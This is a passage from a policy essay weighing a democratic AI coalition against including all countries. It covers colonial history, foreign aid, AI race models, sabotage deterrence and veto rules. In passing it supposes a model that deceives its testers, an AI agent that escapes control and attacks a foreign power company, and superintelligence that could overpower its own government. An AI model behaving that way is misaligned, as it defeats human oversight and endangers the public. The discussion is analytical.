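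A coalition could give a similar job to an AI system, with instructions to look after outsiders. The AI might know more about Kenyans' needs than any British official knew about Indians'. That would deal with the problem of ignorance but not the problem of motive, because the coalition's voters could have the AI's instructions changed whenever outsiders' interests became inconvenient.

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Amartya Sen argues that Bengal had enough food for everyone, but wartime speculation kept much of it off the market and rural workers couldn't afford the rest. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, points out that Bengal grew barely enough rice even in a normal year. In February 1943 a Bengal minister put the harvest at 6.9 million tons and the need at 9.3 million.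 On either account, imported grain would have saved lives.

Leo Amery, the British minister for India, asked the war cabinet for grain on 31 July. The cabinet blamed the shortage on hoarding and offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, together less than 2% of the tonnage Bengal needed in a year. In September it refused to divert ships. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that starving Bengalis mattered less to the war effort than starving Greeks. But he thought Churchill underestimated how responsible people in Britain felt for the empire.

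People in Britain had little chance to act on that feeling. A Calcutta newspaper complained in October that censors had kept almost all news of the famine from them until a fortnight or so earlier. In an essay republished as Marcellus' *Illusions of empire*, Sen argues that this is a general problem, because a free press and free elections make it hard to keep colonial subjects in check. The journalist Amit Roy quotes him contrasting Bengal with Britain, where serious undernourishment was disappearing in the same years. The same cabinet was ultimately responsible for both populations during the same shipping shortage, but only people in Britain could vote it out.

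A vote alone might not have prevented famine. Bengal had its own ministers, who answered to an assembly elected by a minority of adults, but they controlled no ships, and the governments in London and Delhi pressed them to say that food was sufficient. In the 1840s Ireland held about a sixth of the seats in the British Parliament, although few Irish people could vote, and about a million people still died in its famine.

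Sen's claim that functioning democracies avoid famine is also disputed. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003), Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that the events of 1966–67 in Bihar, in independent India, are a counterexample. There is better support for the more modest finding by Besley and Burgess, cited by Ó Gráda, that Indian state governments gave more disaster relief where newspaper circulation was higher and elections made politicians more accountable.

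### Settlers and the Algerian assembly

Algeria illustrates the danger from settlers that Mill described. In 1947 France gave it an assembly of 120 members. French citizens, nearly all of them settlers, elected 60, and the rest of the Muslim population elected the other 60. There were about 900,000 settlers and 7.7 million Muslims, so a settler had more than eight times as much representation as a Muslim. A quarter of the members could also require a two-thirds majority, which allowed the settlers to block any reform. The officials who ran the 1948 election still rigged the Muslim vote to keep nationalists out.

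Algeria's war of independence from France began in 1954 and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Voters in France, whose sons were being conscripted to fight it, eventually chose to end French rule there. About 75% of French voters approved self-determination for Algeria in January 1961, and more than 90% of those in mainland France approved the peace terms in April 1962.

Even if an AI coalition sent no settlers abroad, its mining companies and investors could have large interests in outsiders' territory, and they would have votes and lobbyists at home.

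### The Philippines and Puerto Rico

The United States took both territories from Spain in 1898. In the Insular Cases, which began in 1901, the Supreme Court held that Congress could govern such islands without extending the whole Constitution to their inhabitants.

American forces fought Filipinos who wanted independence, in a war that probably killed more than 200,000 civilians, mostly through disease and hunger. American policy later became much milder. Filipinos elected an assembly in 1907, and in 1934 Congress set a ten-year transition to independence. The United States kept its promise on 4 July 1946, even though Japan had occupied the islands during the transition. Self-interest had helped to produce the promise, since American farmers wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and labour unions wanted to keep Filipino workers out.

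Puerto Ricans have been American citizens since 1917 and have elected their own governor since 1948. Residents of the island can't vote for president, and their one representative in Congress can't vote on the final passage of laws.

José Luis Vaello Madero lost his vote in national elections when he moved from New York to Puerto Rico in 2013. He also lost his entitlement to disability payments, because Congress funds that programme in the states but not in Puerto Rico, and the government later demanded $28,081 back. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that Congress may make this distinction.

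Puerto Rico's position also has advantages. Residents pay no federal income tax on most local income, which was the Court's main justification. They can also gain full voting rights by moving to a state such as Florida, an option that people outside an AI coalition might not have.

### Germany, Japan and the end of empires

The occupations of Japan and West Germany are the best evidence that a victorious democracy can hand power back. Japanese women voted for the first time in 1946, and Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952. West Germans elected a national government in 1949, and the occupation formally ended in 1955.

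The United States became generous towards Germany and Japan only after a harsh start. In 1945 American commanders in Germany had orders not to rebuild the economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. By 1947 the United States wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union and was tired of paying to feed them. Britain had begun rationing bread at home in 1946, something it had not done during the war, partly because it had to feed its zone of Germany. Both defeated countries also had industry and some experience of elections, so restoring self-government was easier than it would have been in many colonies.

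The United States wanted military bases in Okinawa and governed the islands until 1972, twenty years after the rest of Japan regained its independence.

Britain left India in 1947 and most of its African colonies between 1957 and 1968. Britain was deep in debt after the Second World War, nationalist movements had made colonies harder to govern, and both superpowers opposed the old empires. The Netherlands and France, also democracies, fought long wars before leaving Indonesia and Algeria.

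### What the better cases had in common

| | Rival | End date | Cost of staying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos | Sparta | None | Low | Men killed, others enslaved |
| Algeria | Soviet Union | None until 1962 | Very high after 1954 | War, then independence |
| Philippines | Japan | Set in 1934 | Competition for American farmers | Independence on schedule in 1946 |
| Puerto Rico | Soviet Union, until 1991 | None | Low | Local self-government, no national vote |
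| Okinawa | Soviet Union and China | None until 1969 | Low compared with the value of the bases | Return to Japan in 1972 |
| West Germany and mainland Japan | Soviet Union | Conditions instead of a date | High | Self-government |

When a dominant democracy has a rival, it seems to treat people better if it wants their cooperation, and worse if they have only a useful location or can serve as an example. America needed willing German and Japanese allies, so it had a reason to treat them well. Athens feared that mercy to Melos would encourage other cities to rebel.

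The burden of staying fits the outcomes better. The rulers that left usually bore a heavy burden by staying, or had voters who stood to gain from leaving. Soldiers were a large part of that burden, and drones could replace many of them. French voters might have tolerated the Algerian war for much longer if drones had fought it in place of French soldiers.

Opinion at home mattered most when people knew what was happening and it affected them. The Athenians who changed their minds about Mytilene had to face what they had voted for the day before, while the British public in 1943 barely knew of the Bengal famine. A public that learned about outsiders mainly from government-controlled AI would be in the same position as the British public.

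Setting an end date also helps, because staying past it means breaking a public promise. But Congress set the date for Philippine independence when powerful American groups already wanted to leave. A date that a coalition sets before it becomes dominant would be harder to keep, because powerful groups might want to stay by the time it arrives.

These cases are few and well known, and several causes acted together in each, so we can't tell from them how much each condition contributes. Still, a decisive strategic advantage would remove the rival and make staying much easier, which is worrying.

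### What a vote is worth

Two studies of the United States come closer to isolating the effect of a vote. Southern officials used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from registering, whether or not they could read, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the tests. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines what then happened to the money Southern states gave local governments, nearly three quarters of which was for education.

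The study compared spending before and after the act, between counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and between Southern states that had used the tests and those that had not. If counties with larger Black populations were going to get more money even without the act, the increase should have appeared in both groups of states. Before the act, the relationship between a county's Black population share and its funding had followed similar trends in both groups.

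Black registration rose from 34% to 57% in the states that had used literacy tests and from 60% to 71% in the others. In the states that lost their tests, counties received about 5% more state money per person over the following decade and a half for each additional ten percentage points of Black population. The average county gained 12.4%. The published version of *Valuing the Vote* covers twenty years and has slightly larger estimates. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports these as 0.57% for each percentage point, or 16.4% overall.

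If the effect stayed linear, an all-Black county would have gained 50–57%. This implies that while the tests were in force, it received about two thirds of what it would have received without them, which was unjust but far from total neglect.

Black voters made these gains while they were a minority in every Southern state and the region had no Black governors. Governor George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, was courting Black voters by the 1970s. White politicians could win Black votes by paving roads and funding schools without taking those services away from others. A minority vote would help outsiders less on a question that must be settled one way for everyone, such as which values to give an AI.

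American states gave women the vote at different times, and *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) compares changes in states that had just done so with changes in states that had not. Local public health spending rose suddenly after women got the vote, and the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

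Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents. That pattern is hard to explain by general progress, even if the states that gave women the vote early were more reform-minded. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) cite estimates that women's suffrage raised health spending by 36%, social spending by 24% and school spending per pupil in the South by 29%.

Fathers presumably cared about their children, yet thousands more children died each year when only fathers could vote than after mothers could vote too. If fathers' votes protected their own children this imperfectly, voters in Ohio are unlikely to reliably protect children in Malawi.

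### Foreign aid as a measure of concern

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much weight voters put on people abroad. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, reports that its main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their national income, down from 0.34% in 2024. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest drop on record.

A simple model turns aid into a weight. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the richer they are, in inverse proportion to their income. Average income is about $60,000 in the donor countries and perhaps $1,500 in the poorest ones, so a dollar does 40 times as much good in the poorest countries. A voter who is content with the present level of aid must therefore give a poor foreigner's welfare a weight w, relative to a compatriot's, for which

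w / 1,500 ≤ 1 / 60,000.

So w is at most 1/40. If only half of each dollar reaches the people it is meant for, w could be as high as 1/20.

Official aid is a poor measure of concern for several reasons:

- Some of it isn't spent abroad. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts spending on refugees inside donor countries at $23 billion, or 13% of the total.
- It can serve the donor's own security. Counting money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, more than all the least developed countries together.
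- It leaves out private gifts, money that migrants send home and access to markets. It also excludes most military aid and peacekeeping, as Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income* explains.
- Voters may not know how much their governments give. Americans have typically guessed that about a quarter of the federal budget went to aid, when the true figure was about 1%.
- The recipients have their own governments. People might feel more responsible for those they rule, as Amery thought the British did, or might treat them worse because they can take their land.

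The weight a dominant democracy gives outsiders could therefore range from about 1/40, as for distant foreigners, to about 2/3, as for Black Southerners under the literacy tests. I expect it to be nearer the lower end, because Black Southerners were citizens and had federal courts and a national protest movement on their side.

Aid also shows how quickly generosity can shrink. American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, to about 0.1% of national income. The other donors together cut theirs by only about 8%, and the EU members among them gave 0.42% of their income. Outsiders who rely on goodwill would therefore probably do better under a coalition than under the United States alone. But nearly all the large donors are cutting aid. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projection that aid will fall by a further 6.9% this year. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize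 higher military spending* (2026) finds that the largest donors are putting defence first.

### Autocratic empires

Defenders of a democratic coalition can fairly reply that autocracies have often treated their subjects worse. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his personal property from 1885, and his system of forced rubber collection contributed to perhaps millions of deaths. Campaigners in Britain and the United States publicised the abuses, and the Belgian parliament took the colony from him in 1908. The worst of the violence then subsided, although forced labour continued. Portugal's dictatorship was still fighting to keep its African colonies when army officers overthrew it in 1974, and all the colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

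Rule by a domestic autocrat can also be disastrous. China's famine of 1959–61 killed roughly 30 million people under the country's own government. Belarusians have no effective vote now, so rule by a coalition of democracies would take less away from them than from Kenyans or Brazilians, whose elected governments it could overrule.

The reply is weaker where voters want what outsiders have. Mill observed that the Spanish crown tried, with little success, to protect Indigenous Americans from Spanish settlers. He doubted that a government answerable to Spanish public opinion would have tried. Britain's king restricted settlement west of the Appalachians in 1763, and the elected governments of the independent United States later opened the land to settlers. The comparison with autocracies is a good reason to prefer a democratic coalition to an autocratic one, but it doesn't show that outsiders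 would do as well without a vote as with one.

### What abundance would change

With great wealth, a country would sacrifice much less by being generous. The Bengal famine might well not have happened if Britain had had spare ships, because even Churchill's cabinet was weighing lives against the war effort and had nothing to gain from the deaths themselves.

The model used for aid predicts that voters who give outsiders 1/40 of the weight they give themselves would raise outsiders' incomes to 1/40 of their own. If AI gave each of the coalition's 760 million people an income of $6 million a year, a hundred times the average in today's donor countries, the other 7.4 billion people would each have $150,000 a year. Paying for all of the outsiders' income would take about a quarter of the coalition's. If the coalition instead gave 0.26% of its income, the share donors give now, each outsider would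 receive about $1,600 a year, which would still double the income of the poorest.

The history of aid supports the lower figure. Donor countries gave about 0.5% of their income in the early 1960s. Their average income has roughly tripled since then, while incomes in the poorest countries have grown more slowly. Under the model, the share given should have risen, but it has roughly halved. Miller's result is another reason for caution. Boiling milk and washing hands were cheap, and doctors knew that they saved lives, but governments did far more to promote them once women could vote.

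Abundance also does not reduce conflict over things that are still scarce, such as land, military bases and control of what AI systems are trained to value. Okinawans became much richer under American rule, but the American military kept taking their farmland for bases.

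## What shutting rivals out does to safety and the risk of war

Excluding China from a coalition could give the coalition time to be careful, but it could also give China reasons to hurry, steal or attack. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how long the coalition's lead is and how much China fears losing. Public measurements suggest a lead of months, which is probably too short to make a race safe. Developers need time to make AI systems do what their controllers want, and a race gives them less of it.

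### What a lead buys

Suppose an American project is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and finds that its newest model deceives its testers. If fixing the problem takes five months, the project can stop to do it and still be ahead. With a one-month lead, it would have to choose between using a model it doesn't trust and letting China overtake it. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable American lead, and why Forethought thinks a coalition with pooled resources could pause for longer without being overtaken.

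Chip controls are the main way to lengthen the lead, because they slow the rival down without making the leader hurry. Amodei says American export controls have contributed greatly to the country's overall lead in AI. A coalition can enforce them better than the United States alone, since Dutch and Japanese companies make chipmaking equipment that China would otherwise buy.

### A race measured in months

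In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of a race to develop advanced AI. Each team starts with some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the safety level it chose is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is a measure of enmity that runs from 0 to 1. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

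To put this in months, suppose that full safety costs a year's delay, half safety costs six months, and so on. The leader is L months ahead, both sides know it, and the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by being more reckless, with a safety level just below s − L/12. If it accepts defeat, it scores s(1 − e). It therefore accepts defeat as long as

s ≤ L / (12e).

A more careful leader would tempt the follower to cut corners and overtake it. The leader's safest winning choice gives these chances of disaster:

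| Lead | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The one-year delay for full safety is invented, and the percentages depend heavily on it. If full safety took three years, a three-month lead with e = 1 would mean a 92% chance of disaster.

In the formula, halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this two-team case. Chip controls that doubled the American lead would make the race no safer if they also doubled China's fear of losing. A promise not to use AI against China's territory or government could make the race safer if China believed it.

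More teams generally make the race more dangerous. If teams' positions are spread evenly over a year and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This favours a coalition that merges its members' projects. If the projects stay separate, the leading American company's closest rival may be another American company, and then a long lead over China won't make it safe for either company to slow down.

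Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about capabilities increases the danger. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's position, but 67% if both teams know both positions. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead or behind has more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for proposals to reduce fear through openness, unless the openness comes with an agreement to stop.

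### Why winning could be so dangerous

The race model leaves out war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make a race seem necessary also make it unwise. They don't try to show that those beliefs are true.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require a very fast jump in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The case also assumes that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

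If shut out, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons before it was finished, gambling that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over a limited strike. Better security could make an attack more likely, because if China can't keep up by stealing the model weights, attacking may be its only way to avoid defeat.

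Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its need for buildings, electricity and chips makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

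A country that avoided war would still have to control its AI. This would be harder if the technology advanced fast enough to give the country a decisive lead, because there would be little time to test each new system. Failure would also be worse, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat the country's own. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the means to overthrow their own government.

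The step from fear to attack is the least certain. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Chinese leaders would probably also hesitate to start a war because they would be unsure whether the American project was about to succeed.

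The argument also assumes the United States is racing only to protect itself. Amodei wants democracies to lead partly so that they can contain repressive governments and attract other countries. A coalition with those aims might race even if China weren't paying attention. They would also give China more reason to fear a coalition victory.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other does, but would race rather than be left behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race whatever the other did.

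In the paper's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper mistakenly swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even poor verification would be enough to make it the better choice.

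That result depends on the payoffs. This table keeps the 10 and the 1 and changes the others:

| Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −10 | 58% |
| 9 | −10 | 92% |

Someone who thinks an American victory would be nearly as good as mutual restraint, and a Chinese one terrible, would need to be 92% sure that China was complying before choosing restraint. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, which is valued at 10, no amount of confidence would justify restraint. People who agree about the game may therefore still disagree about racing because they differ on how dangerous victory would be.

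*The Manhattan Trap* includes a case in which racing is rational. An American government on the verge of building superintelligence thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. Holding back would be safer if going ahead also carried more than an 11% risk of an equally disastrous war, or if inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

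Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see. They also expect the project to be separate from ordinary uses of AI, so inspectors would learn few other secrets. That separation looks doubtful, since companies train their most advanced models largely to sell them. And if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, it could happen in existing data centres. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient or more dispersed training would make a treaty harder to verify.

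Only countries that could build superintelligence or stop others from building it have to join a deal to limit it. Kenya and Brazil have no project close to the frontier, so giving them a vote would do little to slow a race. A limit that both the United States and China accepted would provide most of the safety benefit of including everyone, and neither country would need a say in the values of the other's AI.

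### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more hopeful about the effects of fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centres if those failed. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes relations between the major AI powers. To make this deterrence more stable, they suggest that governments agree on what would provoke sabotage, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

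Both papers expect rivals to interfere, but they disagree about whether the interference would stay limited. A government might tolerate a ruined training run. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a thousand of its centrifuges around 2010. But Iran's enrichment programme survived, and an AI developer could restart training from a saved copy. Sabotage that only delays a project has to be repeated, and each attack is another chance for the conflict to spread.

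Nuclear deterrence also works partly because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack, whereas progress in AI is harder to see. A Chinese intelligence agency might spot a new American data centre but miss an algorithm that made existing ones ten times as productive. China could then attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one until it was too late.

If deterrence by sabotage worked, no coalition would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and China would keep its bargaining power. Countries that couldn't carry out sabotage would still depend on the goodwill of those that could.

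### How long the lead is

Amodei's image of Marines facing medieval swordsmen assumes a lead of three years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a much smaller gap. He counted the days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

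Open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for sabotage and war. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind. The best open-weight model on Epoch's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an average gap of about four months on Epoch's general index.

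These figures compare open models with closed ones, which isn't the same as comparing China with the United States:

- They leave out models that companies haven't released or offer only to approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The true American lead could be longer.
- They also leave out Chinese models whose weights are secret. If any of these are better than Kimi, the true lead could be shorter.
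- Benchmarks age. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by a single set of tests. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, further improvements hardly raise their scores, so followers look closer than they are.
- Scores don't show how many copies a country can run. With a tenth of the chips, China could have an equally good model but far fewer AI researchers or drone pilots at work.

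The American lead may be longest in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending his government's controls. Those controls have not kept all restricted chips out of China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion, although Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

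A lead of three to seven months is too short for the coalition's argument to work well, because it would allow one or two short pauses but not a year of careful testing. At today's pace, it is also far less than Amodei's image requires.

However, the pace of research could change. If AI made it ten times faster, the leader would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress in three months. The lead could then be nearly as decisive as Amodei suggests, but people would still have only three months to check the systems. China would also have very little time to respond, and might feel it had to act before the speed-up began. Unless AI speeds up safety research just as much, a short lead in a fast intelligence explosion would carry the dangers of both a close race and a decisive victory.

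### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue covers AI in general, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

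The White House wanted to keep the talks modest. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the November meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

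Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Trump also said they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks.

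The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, for instance if an American AI agent got out of control and broke into a Chinese power company. It does much less to reduce the fear of being dominated. None of the announced agreements limits what AI either country may train or lets inspectors into a data centre, so they don't provide the verification that mutual restraint would need. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

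Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Defining "incident" would make the channel more useful. An agreement to let each country's experts examine even one of the other's large data centres would be a bigger step, because it would begin to test whether verification can work.

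## What including everyone costs in vetoes, deadlock and weak agreements

The United States and China have yet to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and a worldwide body would have to satisfy 193 governments. Including them all makes agreement harder mainly when each can block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, a large body can decide about as easily as a small one. But powerful countries rarely accept such a rule on the matters they care about most. Instead, they stay out or insist on a veto, and agreements are limited to what the most reluctant of them will accept.

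### How many should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person who chooses a voting rule without knowing who will be on the winning side of later votes. As more people have to agree, that person can expect less harm from other members' decisions, and none when everyone must agree. But reaching agreement then takes more time and bargaining. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

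Bargaining costs rise steeply as the required vote approaches unanimity. If a group of ten needs only six votes and one member demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all ten, any member can hold out for most of the gain, because no deal can pass without their consent. Buchanan and Tullock also count the good deals that never happen, and think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

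A simple formula behaves this way, though it isn't theirs. Let a be the share of members who must agree, E the harm a person would expect if anyone could decide alone, and d the basic cost of bargaining. The total cost is

E(1 − a) + d/(1 − a),

which is lowest when

a = 1 − √(d/E).

A simple majority is best if E is four times d, two thirds if it is nine times d, and 90% if it is a hundred times d. Different decisions therefore need different rules. Buchanan and Tullock think a person may reasonably insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's basic rights, and prefer no joint decision at all to a weaker safeguard. Changing a superintelligence's values is that kind of decision, unlike choosing the site of its next data centre.

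Single-state control looks good if all that matters is how easily decisions are made. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, accepts that dictatorship is the most efficient rule by that measure, but under that rule everyone else has no protection from the dictator's decisions.

### The most reluctant member

The distance between members' positions matters more than the number of members. The political scientist George Tsebelis showed this in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone who must agree before a change can be made.

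Suppose three countries discuss how strictly to limit AI training, on a scale from 0 (no limits, as now) to 100. Their preferred levels are 10, 40 and 80, and each accepts anything closer to its preference than 0 is. The first country will accept limits up to 20, the second up to 80 and the third any limit at all. The strictest possible limit is 20 if all three must agree and 80 if two are enough. Under unanimity, adding a fourth country that prefers 60 changes nothing, because it would accept everything the first country accepts, but adding one that prefers 0 makes any limit impossible.

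Arild Underdal, who studied fisheries agreements in the north-east Atlantic, called this the law of the least ambitious programme (1980). When every important party must agree, the parties will do only as much as the least enthusiastic one accepts. Underdal limited the law to cases where the parties judge the measure on its own merits, a condition people often forget. If the others can pay the reluctant country, or penalise it for staying out, the limit can rise above 20.

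### Nine countries and 193

If each country accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, nine countries will all accept it 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. All 193 UN members will accept it 0.95¹⁹³ = 0.005% of the time, or about once in 20,000 proposals. For all 193 to agree as often as the nine, each could refuse only about one proposal in 420.

A two-thirds rule requires 6 of the nine or 129 of the 193:

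| Chance that each country accepts | All nine | 6 of 9 | All 193 | 129 of 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | Almost 100% | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 63% | 99.9% | 0.005% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 4% | 73% | Almost 0 | 85% |
| 60% | 1% | 48% | Almost 0 | 3% |

Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal that 70% of countries tend to support is more likely to pass in the larger group than in a group of nine. The larger group's result depends on whether typical support is above or below two thirds, while chance has more influence in the smaller group.

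Countries' votes aren't independent. Countries vote in blocs, diplomats rewrite a text until nobody objects, and governments with little at stake go along with their friends. If the 193 countries formed 20 blocs whose members always voted together, they would reach unanimity 36% of the time.

Disagreement also tends to cluster on particular subjects. Suppose every country accepts the same nine proposals in ten, and each has a 50% chance of accepting the tenth. The average chance of acceptance is still 95%, but all 193 countries now agree 90% of the time. A body like this would look productive while failing on everything controversial, which would surely include control of superintelligence.

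### Where vetoes have caused deadlock

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had agreed. Nobles valued this *liberum veto* as protection against their king. A deputy first used it to end a session in 1652. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws. Rich nobles and foreign governments paid deputies to block taxes and a larger army, and Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the veto. In 1791, a parliament sitting under special rules that allowed majority votes abolished it. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves. If 193 governments each had a veto over AI, anyone who opposed limits would need to win over only one of them.

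Abolishing the veto can make a powerful country refuse to join. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented, inspectors could enter any country and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It expected America's friends to outvote it, and it was already working on its own bomb, which it first tested in 1949. The UN's atomic commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

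The Security Council keeps the great powers participating by giving five of them a veto. In February 2022, 11 of its 15 members supported a resolution deploring the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. In December 2023, 13 members supported a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza, but the United States vetoed it, arguing that it would leave Hamas able to attack Israel again. The Council is therefore least able to act against a permanent member or its ally. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, and Forethought cites the risk of a Council stalemate as a drawback of a UN-led AGI project. It also admits that a coalition would be less legitimate than a UN-led project and less likely to include China.

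The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks there on a treaty to stop making nuclear material for weapons, because it would lock in India's larger stockpile. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty there in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later several still haven't.

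A similar deadlock over AI weapons occurred in November 2026. Members of a convention on inhumane weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations, but any single country could block an agreement.

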